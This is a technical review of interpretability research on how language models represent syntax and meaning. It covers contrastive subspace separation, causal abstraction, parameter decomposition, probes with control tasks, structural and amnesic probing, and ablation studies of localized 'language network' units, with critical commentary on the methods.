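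| Motion block | 51 | 84 |
| Colour block | 85 | 56 |
| Remainder | 72 | 72 |

The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The separation was incomplete, because both tasks also relied on the remainder (last row of the table).

### Syntax and semantics in Pythia

For language models, Saha and colleagues used a different training objective and a different test. They examined GPT-2 XL and two models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a family of open models made for research. For each sentence, they averaged the activations in the next-to-last layer over all tokens. They paired each sentence with a paraphrase from a corpus and with a sentence that had the same grammatical template but different content, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

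They then trained Q with a contrastive loss, which is low when partners are close together and other sentences are far apart. For the syntactic block, the loss is

L(syntax) = −average over i of log [exp(s(xᵢ, xᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(xᵢ, xⱼ)/τ)]

Here xᵢ is a sentence, xᵢ⁺ is its partner with the same template, and the sum runs over other sentences xⱼ. The function s measures how similar the syntactic blocks of two sentences are, and the constant τ sets how much weight the loss gives to the xⱼ most similar to xᵢ. The semantic loss has the same form but uses paraphrases as partners, and training minimises the sum of the two losses.

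The test was retrieval. From 627 new sentences and their generated counterparts, the researchers hid one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same template as the query, and checked whether it was the query's nearest neighbour in each block. They also ran the reverse test, with one matching template among 70 paraphrases. Their score compares the two blocks:

score = (accuracy of the intended block − accuracy of the other block) / accuracy of the intended block

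| Map | Pythia 160M, syntax | Pythia 160M, meaning | Pythia 410M, syntax | Pythia 410M, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A score of 0 means both blocks find the partner equally often, and 1 means only the intended block finds it. With a score of 0.66 for meaning, Pythia 410M's syntactic block still found the paraphrase about a third as often as its semantic block. GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, with scores of 0 for permutations and 0.95 and 0.79 for invertible maps. Syntax and meaning are therefore much easier to separate by choosing directions than by choosing neurons.

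This result is about what the activations contain. Saha and colleagues did not test whether Pythia still writes "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" when the syntactic block is removed, and they name behavioural tests of this kind as a next step. In the networks from their motion experiment, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Pythia might likewise have a direction that sorts sentences by template but make little use of it when predicting the next word.

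The training procedure also imposes part of the separation. Syntax and semantics get different coordinates before training begins, so the blocks cannot overlap in any model. The contrastive loss then pulls together sentences that share a template but differ in content, which pushes meaning out of the syntactic block. The real finding is that the blocks sort new sentences correctly, which neither step guarantees.

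### How much freedom a map should have

A researcher who can transform activations without restriction can find almost any structure in them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher trains a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. She then copies the part representing one variable from one input's run into another's and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

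According to the theorem, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the task if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough for the algorithm's steps, that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer gives each input a distinct activation vector, and that, for each possible output, every layer has some vector that can produce it. Because each input has its own vector, a complex enough map can work like a lookup table.

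The experiments went beyond the theorem, because the match worked even in networks that could not do the task. The correct continuation of one prompt, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", was "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random weights.

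The theorem does not apply to the maps of Saha and colleagues, which are linear. Linear maps also reflected the model's ability better in the experiments on names. As Pythia 410M learned the task, the accuracy of the orthogonal map roughly followed the model's own performance, whereas a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. But the orthogonal map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have solved part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but say they cannot formally justify the preference.

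A limit on the condition number helps only if it is strict. In Saha and colleagues' tests on a vision network, some of the maps had condition numbers of about 10,000. In two dimensions, that is enough to separate directions a hundredth of a degree apart. They also found good separation over a wide range of condition numbers, so the result does not depend on the extreme cases.

Held-out tests can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, provided the new examples differ in the right way. The non-linear maps for the name task worked on new sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training. Saha and colleagues' language experiment does fairly well by this standard, since the test sentences came from a different collection. However, their controls with shuffled labels and random maps cover only recurrent and vision networks. A Pythia model with random weights would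 be a useful control, because even an untrained network preserves some information about which words a sentence contains, and paraphrases often share words. Acevedo and colleagues avoid training a map by averaging the activations of sentences that share a template or a meaning.

### Splitting the weights

All the units so far are parts of a network's activity or groups of its neurons. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

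W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, or subcomponent, measures how much of direction v its input contains and outputs that amount of direction u. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

A matrix can be split into such terms in infinitely many ways. Training searches for a split in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible at each token and can do without the rest. To test whether it can, the procedure removes the subcomponents judged unnecessary, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations that an optimiser picks to do the most damage. The final decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 mattering at any one token. Making up to eight times as many subcomponents available barely changed the number used. By contrast, when the researchers enlarged transcoders, which are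 related to sparse autoencoders and imitate a layer's computation, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion.

The decomposition is only approximate. When the unnecessary subcomponents were removed in various ways, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 27% of its training.

In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every subcomponent that computes queries or keys spanned more than one of the six heads. Large weights in several heads are only weak evidence that the heads work together, so the researchers also removed subcomponents. Removing one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing one head at a time would disrupt only part of this behaviour and might disrupt other behaviours too, much as removing one neuron does in the two-neuron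 example.

Some subcomponents have a recognisable grammatical role. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", while certain key subcomponents respond to "it" and "there". Together they direct attention from the verb to the earlier word in phrases such as "there is". This mechanism is mainly in one attention head, with a smaller part in another. It can mistakenly link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

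The sentence "The princess lost her crown" involves both grammar and word meaning. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched off all but six subcomponents, that probability rose to 0.895. The six form two pathways. One carries information from "princess" that the person is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

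This apparent split into a small module for meaning and a small module for grammar fails the stricter test. When the optimiser partly restored the other subcomponents in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included this test kept 150 subcomponents to explain just one word.

The researchers repeated the strict search with "The prince lost his crown", which has the same grammar. It kept 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the earlier 150 at the same positions. Those 95 included the ones that responded to the verb but not the ones that carried the information about a female person. This is consistent with partly separate processing of grammar and word meaning, but one pair of sentences in a small model is weak evidence.

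## Reading syntax and meaning from each layer

Saha and colleagues separated syntax from meaning in a single layer of each model. Researchers usually find out which layers contain information about either by training a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer.

### Linear probes and control tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the sixth layer of a model distinguishes nouns from verbs. She runs sentences with known parts of speech through the model and records the residual stream h after that layer at each word. She leaves the model's own weights alone and trains only a matrix A and a vector b, so that the formula

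probabilities of the tags = softmax(Ah + b)

gives the right tag a high probability. Softmax is the normalising function that language models also use for their output. The probe is linear because each tag's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h. She then tests the probe on new sentences and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common tag.

High accuracy means that a weighted sum can read the property from the layer, but the model may not use that property. The probe may also have learned the task on its own. For example, "cabinet" is always a noun, so a probe that can recognise the word can memorise its tag.

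Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation. They gave every word a random tag, so that "keys" might always be tagged as a preposition. As a control task, they trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags, which it can do only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives results (in percent) for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

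| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags but was far better at memorising random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent grammar best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

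A probe's low selectivity on a control task may partly reflect the layer it reads. Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn the random tags, but a layer that preserves the identity of each word already contains everything needed to look them up. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite.

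Researchers still use the method, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a check on probe accuracy. The control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from successive points in a model's written reasoning. The likely shortcut was a state's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position.

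### BERT and the classical pipeline

Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program labelled parts of speech, the next analysed the grammar and later ones dealt with meaning. In 2019, probes seemed to reveal the same order inside BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before. BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to words on both sides. It learned by filling in hidden words. GPT-2 and Pythia are decoders, which process text from left to right.

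Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight tasks on a 24-layer BERT. For each task, they started with a probe that could read only the word vectors below the first layer, then trained another that could also read layer 1, and so on to the top. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing). Tenney and colleagues saw the same trend in a second measure, how much weight a probe with access to every layer gave each one. The weights were concentrated on a few layers for syntactic tasks and spread widely for semantic ones.

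Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes limited to the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing that was "smoked". *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar overall order in BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and in a multilingual model, but the information for a single task was spread over several layers.

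Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically. The expected layer followed the pipeline closely, with a correlation of 0.93 across the eight tasks, but the average layer by weight did not (0.32, not significant with so few tasks). They also objected to the expected layer as a measure. A task whose improvement all comes at layer 3 has an expected layer of 3, but a task whose improvement is spread evenly over all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, although nothing special happens in the middle. In BERT, the improvement for every task was largest somewhere in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it was largest in the first layer. The semantic tasks therefore had higher expected layers largely because their improvements were more spread out.

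Niu and colleagues also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which placed surface features such as sentence length at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks scored best between layers 6 and 9 of 12. They then built a probe that learns which layers and words to read, and trained it from 20 random starting points. The rank correlation between a task's preferred layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.50 with the surface tasks included and 0.13 without them. The preferred layer also varied between sentences and between training runs.

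Part of this overlap may come from how the tasks were labelled. The "semantic" tasks included identifying the tense of the verb and whether the subject was singular or plural. One of the paper's reviewers questioned these labels, and Niu and colleagues agreed that both properties are arguably grammatical. A test that treats the singular or plural form as meaning is unlikely to find syntax and meaning in different layers. The evidence still supports the part of the pipeline claim that says syntactic information in BERT is more concentrated than semantic information, but it doesn't establish that BERT finishes one kind of processing before it starts the other.

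### Sentence trees as distances

The probes described so far attach labels to words or phrases. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole grammatical tree of a sentence. In such a tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" stands right next to "was", but it is four links away in the tree:

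was – chef – ran – to – store

"Chef" is only one link from "was", because it was the chef who was out of food. The structural probe is a matrix B that maps each word's vector h to a new space, usually with fewer dimensions, where

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The double bars stand for length. Training adjusts B until these squared distances are as close as possible to the distances in trees that linguists have drawn by hand. The squares make it possible to fit a tree exactly, because each link can be a step of length 1 in a new perpendicular direction. In the example, B could map the five words to these points:

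| Word | Position after B |
|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| ran | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| to | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| store | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from "was" to "store" is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and from "was" to "chef" it is 1. The researcher recovers the tree for a new sentence by connecting all its words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. Hewitt and Manning found matrices that approximated the trees well for ELMo and BERT but not for simple baselines, such as ELMo's word vectors before the network takes context into account.

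In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on ordinary web text, using layer 16 of BERT-large and of two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They then tested the probes on 80,000 controlled sentences designed to mislead them. Adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", disrupted the probes, and a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree, but word predictability made little difference.

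In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". It made more errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, since the verb form then fits either of them. But earlier work cited by Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a nearby noun that matches the subject in number makes a model more confident of the right verb form. The probe can therefore fail on a sentence that the model handles easily.

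These errors could come from the probe or the model. Most linked words in the training text are neighbours, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. A model may also encode trees in a way that no linear map can capture, or encode some of them poorly. Even so, the probes recovered trees far better than the raw activations did. Diego-Simón and colleagues also cite evidence from *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) that syntactic probes do not generalise to sentences with invented words. These probes may therefore rely partly on knowledge about particular words.

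A larger comparison cast doubt on using probe scores to judge how well a model knows grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on BLiMP, a grammar test. Probe accuracy didn't clearly predict a model's overall score or its score on any particular grammatical phenomenon.

### Amnesic probing

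One way to find out whether a model uses what a probe can read is to remove the information and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the final layer of a smaller BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w, the new vector is

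h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
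|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, yet removing this information from BERT's last layer did not hurt its performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment did not change.

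The result for parts of speech is convincing, because removing them did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weaker than the drop from 94% to 7% suggests. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of any vector, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, both removals lowered its accuracy to 4.67%. By the researchers' own criterion, this is no evidence that BERT's final step uses grammatical relations.

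### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues also removed directions, but they found them by averaging instead of training a probe. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter decoder. They used about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words that followed 96 part-of-speech templates. Each sentence had a counterpart with the same template but an unrelated meaning, and nearly all had a paraphrase with a different structure.

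For each sentence, the researchers averaged the model's vectors for other sentences with the same template. Differences in meaning should largely cancel out, which leaves a vector S, the syntactic centroid. They averaged the vectors for the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish to get a semantic centroid T. The sentence itself was in neither average. To remove syntax from the sentence's vector X, they subtracted the part that lies along S:

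X without syntax = X − (X·S / |S|²) S

Replacing S with T removes meaning. As a control, they subtracted the part of X along the centroid of an unrelated template or sentence.

To compare layers, Acevedo and colleagues measured whether matched sentences have matching neighbours. Take the sentences and their paraphrases. For each sentence, the researchers find the nearest other sentence, then check how the paraphrase of that neighbour ranks by closeness to the first sentence's paraphrase. They also do this in the other direction. With N sentences in each set,

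similarity = 1 − (mean rank among paraphrases + mean rank among originals) / N

The result is about 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated and close to 1 if every nearest neighbour matches. The researchers used the same measure for sentences that share a template.

Joining the vectors of the last six tokens end to end gave a syntactic similarity above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the vectors instead lowered it, as one would expect if syntax depends on word order, but it stayed above 0.4. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Averaging raised this similarity, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order.

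These profiles support only part of the old pipeline view. Meaning becomes prominent later than syntax, but syntax remains readable while the model represents meaning. Two smaller decoders, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, had broadly similar profiles, although semantic similarity in Gemma peaked much earlier and then dipped.

### What remains after removing syntax or meaning

Acevedo and colleagues then tested how well they could still read syntax and meaning after each removal. For syntax, they used a linear probe to identify a sentence's template. For meaning, they checked how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest to the sentence. The table gives the best score from any layer of DeepSeek-V3.

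| Removed | Template accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Syntax of an unrelated template | 0.81 | 0.85 |

This is a double dissociation in what can be read from the activations. Removing syntax lowers template accuracy by 0.75 and slightly improves recall, perhaps because sentences with the same structure no longer cluster around the query. Removing meaning lowers recall by 0.19 and leaves template accuracy unchanged. The dissociation index is therefore 0.19, limited by the weaker effect of removing meaning. The two smaller models gave the same pattern. Removing syntax reduced their template accuracy to 0.01 and raised recall from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen and from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma.

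Neither removal is as complete as it may look. A recall of 0.66 is still very high, because three paraphrases picked at random from well over a thousand would almost never include the right one. Some of what remains may be vocabulary, since the paraphrases could share up to 65% of their words with the original. The fall to 0.10 partly reflects the method. The researchers trained the template probe on intact sentences and did not retrain it after the removal, whereas Elazar and colleagues retrained theirs. A new probe might find traces of syntax in other directions. Subtracting the centroid of the correct template also removed exactly the evidence that favours the right answer.

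The effects were less symmetrical on the similarity measure. Removing meaning barely affected syntactic similarity, no more than removing the meaning of an unrelated sentence did. But removing syntax clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, although less than removing meaning did. This is compatible with the rise in recall, because recall depends on whether a sentence stays close to its own paraphrase, while similarity depends on which other sentences are nearby. Those neighbors can change while the sentence and its paraphrase stay together.

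Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that contributes to meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. Alternatively, sentences with the same template may have paraphrases that also share a structure. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We should fairly distribute the tasks" have the same template, and their possible paraphrases "The rules must be followed with care" and "The tasks should be distributed with fairness" share a structure too. Each sentence and its paraphrase would then have matching neighbours partly because of grammar, and removing the template from the originals would lower the score without any loss of meaning. The asymmetry is therefore only weak evidence that meaning depends on syntax in these models.

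The centroids also leave out most of each vector. The share of a vector's squared length that lies along S is

share = (X·S)² / (|X|² |S|²)

and the share along T has the same form. Together, the two centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length, in the central layers. Syntax has the larger share in the early layers and meaning in the central ones. The remainder may include syntax and meaning that averages do not capture, as well as world knowledge.

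Each sentence also has its own semantic centroid, so the method doesn't identify one shared subspace for meaning. Directions found this way may not have any neurons dedicated to them. Acevedo and colleagues also didn't change the vectors while the model was generating text, so their table doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 would write ungrammatical sentences with the right content.

The two kinds of information also emerge at different times in training. Acevedo and colleagues applied their method to copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model saved during training. The syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early, with a sharp rise by step 512 of 143,000. The semantic centroids' share grew later and gradually, mostly in the central layers. Syntax can evidently develop before much sentence meaning does, though this order could also arise in a network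 that later uses the same neurons for both.

### Word senses in decoders and encoders

Sentence meaning and word meaning may be easiest to read in different layers. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of ambiguous words. In one of these, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a task of judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Word meaning was easiest to read around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32. In encoders such as BERT, later layers are usually more informative.

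A 2026 study by Scott and colleagues followed ambiguous words through three decoders, GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved back together by the last ones, even as the model's predictions for sentences using the two senses continued to diverge. One plausible reason is that a decoder's last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, so they no longer need to keep the current word's senses apart. By contrast, an encoder like BERT predicts the word at its own position. A researcher who examined only a decoder's last layer could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money.

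## Removing neurons to see which abilities fail

Researchers use ablation to test whether a model needs the information a probe can read. They silence chosen units while the model runs and test which abilities fail. The result depends on what replaces the silenced activity and on what researchers compare the damage with.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Suppose a neuron's activation at "cabinet" is 5.2 in "The keys on the cabinet" and 4.8 in "The key on the cabinet", and averages 5.0 over many sentences. The activation is a large constant plus a small amount that depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. To remove the neuron's contribution in the first example, a researcher can replace 5.2 with one of three values.

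| Method | New activation | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | A value the neuron never normally takes |
| Mean ablation | 5.0 | A typical value that doesn't indicate number |
| Resampled ablation | 4.8 | The value for a singular subject |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but here it changes the neuron's activation by 5.2, thirteen times the difference between plural and singular. If the model then writes nonsense, the cause may be the missing constant rather than the loss of information about agreement. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* makes this objection to zero ablation in general, because activations are seldom zero. Mean ablation causes less of this disruption, but setting several neurons to their averages can still create a pattern that no real sentence produces. Resampled ablation, also called activation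 patching, takes every value from a real input.

Resampling tests only what differs between the two inputs. A neuron that is equally active for "keys" and "key" keeps its value, so resampling misses it even if the model couldn't write a sentence without it. The method therefore suits narrow questions, such as which units encode whether the subject is singular or plural, better than broad ones, such as which units the model needs for English.

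Whatever the replacement, researchers still need random removal as a baseline, and this baseline matters more as they remove more units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports these average percentage-point drops in accuracy after removing the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical patterns.

| Share of units removed | Most responsive units | Random units |
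|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Removing 5% of neurons is the least convincing experiment because, as the last column shows, removing a random 5% does nearly as much harm. Without that comparison, it would look like the most convincing one.

### Outlier neurons and self-repair

A random baseline controls for the number of units removed but not for the size of their activations. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a model can fail badly if engineers store these values less precisely. Suppose a model has ten such outliers among 131,072 units. A random sample of 164 units will include one only about once in 80 tries. If a researcher's chosen set includes one, removing the set may disable the model while removing a random set does almost nothing, so the chosen set will look specialised for whatever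 ability the researcher tested.

A researcher who removes neurons can mistake ones that matter to the whole model for ones specific to a single ability. To guard against this, she can exclude the most active neurons beforehand, or compare the results with those from removing random neurons with the same typical activation size from the same layers. She can also test an ability that the removal should not affect. If grammar, arithmetic and recall of facts all fail together, the removed neurons may be important to everything the model does.

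Removing a unit can also understate its role, because later layers can compensate for the damage, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the score of "are" over "is", and a later head adds 1. The later head can also copy the plural from "keys", but it contributes less when the stream already contains that information. If a researcher removes the first head, the later one may add 3 points instead of 1. The total then falls only from 4 to 3, although the first head had supplied 3 of the original 4 points.

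A model can compensate for an ablation without a backup head because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its final scores. If the ablation makes the stream smaller, rescaling magnifies everything that remains. Researchers can look for this compensation, called self-repair, by removing suspected backups together, or by measuring how much a head adds directly to the score before later layers respond.

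### A language network in ten models

The best-known search for a language module in these models uses the localizer task from brain research. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of pronounceable non-words, each twelve items long. The paper illustrates the contrast with two shorter examples, "the dog chased the cat all day long" and "lut ree umly lond e wam goving hom".

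They recorded the residual stream after each layer and treated each of its entries as a unit. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer, so it has 131,072 units. For each unit, they compared the size of its activation in the two conditions with Welch's t-test:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions. If a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, t is about 2.7 when both standard deviations are 0.8, but about 11 when they are 0.2. For a given difference in averages, t is therefore higher for units that respond more consistently within each condition. AlKhamissi and colleagues defined a model's language network as the 1% of units with the highest t values, which is about 1,310 units in the Llama model.

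They then set these units to zero in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models all continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", while removing random units left its answer unchanged. Removing even 0.125% of the units, about 164 in the Llama model, lowered scores on two tests of grammar and one of general language understanding by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

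The units also responded somewhat like the human language network. They were more active for ordinary sentences than for scrambled words, sentences with invented content words, or lists of non-words. They also responded less to equations and computer code than to ordinary language.

This is good evidence that the units matter, but it doesn't show that they form a module, because no other ability survived their removal. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the brain differs in this respect. A person with severe aphasia can still solve a number puzzle presented without words, but a language model receives every task as text. Once it can't process sentences, it also fails at arithmetic problems and geography questions. The contrast used to select the units is also too broad to separate grammar from meaning.

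### Weaker results for reasoning and social tasks

The same method worked less well for other abilities. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. If these units supported demanding thought, removing them should have done the most harm on the hardest questions in a mathematics test, but this happened clearly in only three of ten models. To find social reasoning units, they contrasted ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Removing these units had the expected effect in four of ten models.

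Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these searches in 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They removed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, drawing the random set 15 times. On three social tests and three mathematical ones, removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the bottom or random units. On one mathematics test, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top or random units. On all three social tests, removing the units from the arithmetic contrast lowered accuracy more than removing those from the social contrast.

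Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least activated. But setting an inactive unit to zero would change almost nothing, so the damage from removing these units suggests that many of them were useful. They may have responded no more strongly to hard problems than to easy ones. Comparing two kinds of arithmetic doesn't identify the units that both kinds need, including those used for addition.

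Small sets of stories are another likely cause. With ten stories in each condition and more than 100,000 units, many units will differ between the conditions by chance. Even if no unit had anything to do with false beliefs, about one in a hundred would pass a one-sided test at the 1% level, and a researcher who always takes the top 1% would still select a full set of units. This is much less of a problem for the language network because of the 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words.

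*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a more positive result from 20 models. Its ablations suggest that units for reasoning about other people's beliefs also support pragmatic reasoning, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. However, given Jamaa and colleagues' results, random units would be an easier baseline to interpret than the least active units, which the study used as its control.

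### Whether outliers explain the language network

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* offers a simpler explanation of AlKhamissi and colleagues' result. A method that looks for differences in activation may tend to pick outlier neurons because their activations are so large. Setting those neurons to zero would ruin the model's output whether or not they were specially connected with language.

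The second half of this objection is strong. AlKhamissi and colleagues used zero ablation, and their random sets would mostly have missed any outliers. The first half is weaker, because Welch's test divides the difference by the spread. Making a unit's activations 20 times larger would multiply both the difference and the standard deviations by 20, so t would stay the same. A unit with large activations gets a high score only if it also responds consistently to the contrast. Jamaa and colleagues' results support this. If the localizer selected critical outliers regardless of the contrast, removing the top reasoning units should have been disastrous, and it was not.

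An outlier could still respond consistently to sentences. Non-words break into unusual fragments, which might change the activity of units that help to stabilise the whole network. Repeating the experiment without the largest units, and with mean or resampled ablation, would help check this. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected units differently and found similar results with all three kinds of ablation.

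### Sixty-seven grammatical patterns

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applies the localizer to a much narrower contrast, between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP's pairs. For each pattern, the researchers took 500 pairs and found the 1% of residual stream units that differed most between the two versions. They then repeated the search on another 500 pairs. Averaged across seven models, the two sets overlapped by between 63% and 95%, depending on the pattern.

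To check for outliers, they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random and searched again. The two sets overlapped by 1.03%, compared with 1.00% expected by chance. The search therefore doesn't pick units just because their activations are unusually large, as the formula for t already suggested. The control can't rule out an outlier that reacts consistently to real errors, because its sentences contained none.

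The ablation results are less decisive than the averages make them look. Removing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. DeepSeek may have compensated for the damage, or its grammar may depend on directions that don't line up with single units. Across the 67 patterns, the localizer's consistency, measured as the overlap between the units it selected from each half of the data, also had no significant relationship with the damage from removal.

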